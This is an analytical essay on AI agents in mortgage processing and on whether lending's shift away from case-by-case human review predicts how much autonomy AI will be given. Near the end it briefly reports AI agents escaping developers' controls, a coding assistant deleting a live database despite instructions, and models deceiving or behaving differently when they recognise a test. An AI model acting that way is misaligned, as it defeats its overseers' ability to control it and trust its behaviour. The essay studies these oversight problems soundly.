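An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task with several steps. It might read a couple's bank statements, detect a missing page, email them to request it and enter their savings in the application. Earlier software could calculate a debt-to-income ratio once someone had typed in the figures, but it had difficulty with documents that came in many formats.

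Some lenders also use AI agents to talk to customers. In 2024 Better, an online lender, introduced a voice assistant called Betsy to answer borrowers' questions and collect missing details. In 2025 United Wholesale Mortgage, which lends through independent brokers, introduced Mia, an assistant that can phone a broker's past clients about refinancing. Since December 2025, Freddie Mac has allowed lenders to use the text of its guide as data in generative AI tools, which makes it easier to build tools that answer questions about its rules.

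AI agents take over work from loan processors and assistants, including some of the checking that was supposed to catch errors before the underwriting software's recommendation took effect. They do not usually replace the software itself. A lender that wants to sell a standard loan still normally sends the application through Desktop Underwriter or Loan Product Advisor to get the credit recommendation.

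A small error in interpreting income can matter. The couple earn $3,500 a month, paid in two installments of $1,750. If an agent wrongly concludes that they are paid every two weeks, it will count 26 payments a year instead of 24 and calculate a monthly income of about $3,790. Their debt payments would then appear to take 34 percent of their income instead of 37. Desktop Underwriter would process the incorrect figure the same way as the correct one.

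Even a very accurate agent will make mistakes in many files. Suppose it reads each fact correctly 99 percent of the time, a file has 50 facts, and errors are independent. The chance that the whole file is correct is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61 percent, so roughly two files in five contain an error. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the lender doesn't know in advance which ones are.

National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* describes the audit trail a lender needs when a language model extracts information from documents. It should show where each figure came from, how the lender independently validated it, whether an employee changed it and how the final figure entered the lender's records. Steve Butler, the chief executive of TRUE, said Fannie Mae was "reinforcing that lenders remain responsible", not asking them to slow down their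 use of AI. This interpretation benefits TRUE, which sells AI software to lenders, but it is consistent with Fannie Mae's letter.

With such a record, an employee could see that the agent had multiplied $1,750 by 26 and compare this with the dates on the pay stubs, instead of having to redo the agent's work or trust the total. But a record helps only if someone examines it. If 99 facts out of 100 are correct, an employee who checks every one will rarely find an error and may soon stop looking closely. A lender could instead have software compare each figure with a second source, such as a payroll database, and send employees only the figures that don't match.

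Licensing keeps people in another part of the process, because the SAFE Act of 2008 requires individuals who take mortgage applications and negotiate loan terms for pay to be licensed by a state or registered through a bank. Applicants for a state license must provide fingerprints, take classes and pass an exam, requirements an AI agent cannot meet. Purely clerical work is exempt, so an agent can collect the couple's bank statements, but a lender that let it negotiate their interest rate would be taking a legal risk. Freddie Mac reviews lenders for compliance with both the SAFE Act and its own AI rules.

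The license requirement preserves the conversation between borrower and loan officer more than human judgment about credit. A licensed loan officer can explain the terms to a borrower and take the application without influencing whether Desktop Underwriter accepts it. The employee who checks the borrower's income may affect the result more, but often does not need a license.

Lenders could remove too many of these checks, as Countrywide did with its High Speed Swim Lane, which let the processor who entered the data also validate it and clear the loan to close. A single AI agent that read the pay stubs, confirmed its own figures and cleared the conditions would have the same weakness. It would not earn a bonus for speed, but it could repeat the same error about pay dates in thousands of files before anyone noticed. A second agent using the same language model might also miss the error, so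 an independent check requires a different source of information or a person who looks at the original documents.

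## What the lending record implies for how much autonomy AI is given

The history of mortgage underwriting can support two opposite predictions about AI. One is that human review will shrink to exceptional cases in other fields, as it did in lending once software was cheaper and measurably better than underwriters. High stakes and heavy regulation did not keep people in charge of individual loans. The other is that people will keep control of AI systems even if they give up individual decisions, as they did in mortgage lending. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae gave autonomy only to narrow, tested software that could return a few fixed answers, and they made lenders liable for the facts behind those answers.

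Both readings accept that case-level oversight declined. They differ over what caused the decline and whether system-level oversight was an adequate replacement.

### Competition and the underwriters

The erosion reading resembles the broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through small steps. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plan by AI systems to seize power. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI. The paper's examples of decisions that companies have already delegated are product recommendations, trading and logistics, so applying the argument to mortgages is an inference.

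*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several pressures, two of which existed in lending. The first is that a firm can copy software cheaply but has to train experts for years, which helps explain why lenders with underwriting software got through the refinancing boom of 1998 without adding many staff. The second is that firms stop investing in a skill once they expect software to replace it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the software harder to do without. When the pandemic made auto lenders' models less reliable, the lenders could not quickly find more people to review loans. The paper adds that long use of automated systems weakens the critical thinking overseers need, so the remaining reviewers may also get worse at the job. However, it is a position paper, and the studies of lending did not test whether underwriters lost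 skill this way.

Freddie Mac, a main buyer of lenders' loans, had promised to accept the results of its underwriting software, Loan Prospector, and that promise better explains why lenders began using it. Competition over cost and accuracy doesn't explain the early adoption, because early users saw little or no net saving and Freddie Mac told lenders to use credit scores before it knew how its model compared with underwriters. This makes the precedent more worrying in one respect, because Freddie Mac made the promise without waiting for proof that its model was better. It also means that the change depended on decisions by Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. Although nobody chose to remove underwriters from most American mortgages, the two companies could have required a human credit judgment on every loan.

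Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labor, so replacing that labor can remove a safeguard that nobody designed. Subprime lending is a small example, because lenders that dropped their staff's checks on borrowers unintentionally made the default models less accurate. But the lending record does not show the permanent loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Congress and regulators rewrote the rules after the crisis, and people at Fannie Mae still decide what Desktop Underwriter may accept.

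*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The decline of case-level review in lending did not require such progress, because a fairly simple formula was enough.

### Regulation and the centralized score

In *Formulaic Transparency*, Bhidé (2017) blames regulation more than competition for the loss of discretion in consumer lending. In interviews, Bhidé found that large US banks with national branch networks did not let local staff override a score. Some smaller lenders did, and accepted a greater risk of trouble with examiners. The Swedish bank Handelsbanken and ten other large European banks all allowed some overrides, which European rules had never discouraged. If cheap scoring had been enough to end discretion, discretion should have ended in Europe too.

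The comparison is suggestive, but the European banks lent mostly to existing customers. Their staff had better reasons to override a score because they already had information about these customers and were anxious not to lose them over a mistaken rejection. Bhidé also reports that large US banks restricted discretion in small-business lending, where regulators do not discourage it, which suggests that a bank's size matters too. In the SCHUFA case, a German court found that banks almost always refused consumers with insufficient scores, even without American-style pressure to do so.

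Regulation therefore probably sped up the decline of discretion without being its only cause. Its role matters for AI because a government can change a rule that penalizes exceptions. Bhidé argues that technology did not make this decline inevitable, and that US banks could have used technology to improve case-by-case lending instead.

Bhidé also thinks the standard credit score made lending worse. It omits income and assets, so lenders that rely on it approve some people who can't repay and refuse others who could. It also exposes investors to what Bhidé calls "FICO risk". If the market suddenly demands a higher return for holding loans chosen by score, everyone's securities fall in value together. As evidence that closer review works better, Bhidé notes that about 9 percent of credit card balances were more than 90 days late, while only about 2.5 percent of small-business loans were more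 than 31 days late. The comparison is weak evidence about human judgment because the two kinds of loan go to very different borrowers, but the argument about shared risk doesn't depend on it.

### Control over the system

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept part of the erosion reading. They expect that if a person has to approve every AI action, that person will usually become a rubber stamp, or a less safe system that doesn't require approval will win out. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight. People can also audit a system, monitor it for unusual behavior, restrict what it can access, or make it stop automatically when it passes a safety limit. Their examples of software that predicts people's behavior include insurance and criminal justice, so the comparison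 with mortgages is again an inference.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because organizations will want to see it work in less critical settings first. Credit scoring followed that path. Finance companies and card issuers used it for decades before most mortgage lenders did. But most of the delay came before Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae decided to trust a score. Once they released their software, it took only six years to reach most of the loans they bought.

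*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against confusing access to a tool with reliance on it. Many lenders, for example, signed up for Desktop Underwriter before they used it much. But they later came to rely on it, so light use at first is poor evidence that people will keep making the decisions.

The guide uses doctors as an example of restraint in using AI. Many use it to transcribe their notes, but only about 12 percent reported in 2024 that they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation with keeping doctors from handing their decisions to AI. In lending, liability encouraged people to defer to the software, because approving a loan against its advice exposed the lender to examiners and buyback demands, while following the advice was usually safer. The effect of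 liability depends on whom the law blames when a person and a machine disagree. If courts came to treat an AI diagnosis as the normal standard of care, a doctor who overruled it would face a similar risk to a lender who overruled the software.

Mortgage buyers did assign liability, as in the delegation reading, but mostly for breaking rules and much less for making loans that failed. Bhidé notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have offered better terms to lenders with low default rates. This would have encouraged lenders to investigate borrowers more thoroughly, but it would also have held back new lenders such as Countrywide. The two companies' terms instead favored volume.

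Countrywide later ignored its own quality reviewers, which shows that system-level oversight depends on managers willing to act on what reviewers find. AI agents escaped their developers' controls in several incidents in 2026. Afterward, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

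Some problems are also invisible to any one company. An essay in Limn describes how card issuers closed unused accounts and cut credit limits in the spring of 2009. Suppose a borrower has two cards, each with a $5,000 limit, and owes $4,000 on one and nothing on the other. The borrower is using 40 percent of the available credit. If the issuer closes the unused card, that rises to 80 percent, which would lower the borrower's score by 10 points on the invented scorecard. In 2009, some real FICO scores fell by more than 50 points this way. Under the fine print of card contracts, a lower score could trigger a much higher interest rate, which made the debt harder to repay.

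Each lender in this chain could have had a well-validated model and acted sensibly on it. The essay proposes that governments intervene at the score, because the score connects the lenders. This supports the idea that people can control the system as a whole, but only if someone is responsible for effects that no single lender's tests would reveal.

### From scorecards to AI agents

The lending record suggests that people will stop reviewing most individual decisions, and that system-level oversight can sometimes replace that review. AI agents differ from scorecards in ways that can strengthen one conclusion and weaken the other.

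Loan Prospector could return "accept" or "caution", and its worst mistake on an application was a bad loan of known size. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and some may do damage that nobody anticipated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. To catch such a mistake in time, a reviewer would have to follow the agent's work step by step, which takes far longer than reading one recommendation. Organizations that use agents are therefore under more pressure than lenders were to stop reviewing each case, even though stopping is more dangerous.

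A scorecard also gives the same total whenever it receives the same facts. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether agents are similarly consistent by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then:

consistency on that task = (2p − 1)²

An agent's overall consistency is its average consistency across tasks. Suppose two agents each handle 80 percent of loan files correctly. Agent A always succeeds with salaried borrowers and always fails with the self-employed, who account for a fifth of the files, so its consistency is 1. Agent B has an 80 percent chance of success on every file, so its consistency is only 0.36. A lender using Agent A can send self-employed borrowers to an underwriter, but a lender using Agent B has no simple rule for choosing which files need a person.

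Lending and agent work also differ in feedback. Freddie Mac could judge its model clearly by counting defaults, though this took about three years. Some agent work can be checked much sooner. For example, checking against a payroll database can reveal the same day that an agent misread a pay stub, so agents may be given autonomy over such tasks faster than underwriting software was. But advising a couple on which loan suits them has no agreed measure of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. System-level oversight requires results to monitor, so the lending record gives little support for relying on such oversight in open-ended work.

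Rare disasters are also hard to measure. If an agent does something ruinous once in 10,000 tasks, a company that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it happen.

Freddie Mac could also inspect its own formula and decide when to change it, though it kept the weights secret from lenders. A firm that rents an AI model from a developer may be unable to do either, and the model may change before the firm knows how its earlier decisions turned out. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, although their tests predate the strongest models of late 2026. System-level oversight is therefore less trustworthy when the model changes, unless the firm can keep a tested version and repeat its tests before switching. Many organizations seem to prefer stable models for important decisions about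 people. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software for such decisions and found that most relied on simple statistical models with a small set of hand-chosen facts.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought most standard mortgages, so they could set common standards and refuse loans that did not meet them. Businesses buy AI agents separately and for many purposes. Without a dominant buyer to declare the machine's answer final, case-level review may decline more slowly, and some firms may keep it, as the European banks Bhidé describes did. But there may also be no one able to compare error rates across firms or penalize them for bad decisions. If many agents run on the same few models, many firms could make the same mistake with no common oversight. A regulator or a large insurer could provide some of that oversight.

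A scorecard cannot act strategically, and of all its differences from AI, this one most weakens the case for system-level oversight. It adds up points and cannot tell a test from a real application. The people around it did act strategically, for example when borrowers invented incomes or when Countrywide's staff earned bonuses for getting audit findings overturned. Auditors can respond to such people with independent records and separate reviewers, but they could always assume that the software itself would treat an audited file like any other.

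Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by testing models, examining their internal workings and adding safeguards outside them. But if a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it, 1,000 clean test results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. No scorecard or underwriting system ever did this, so the lending record can't show whether those methods would work on a model that does.
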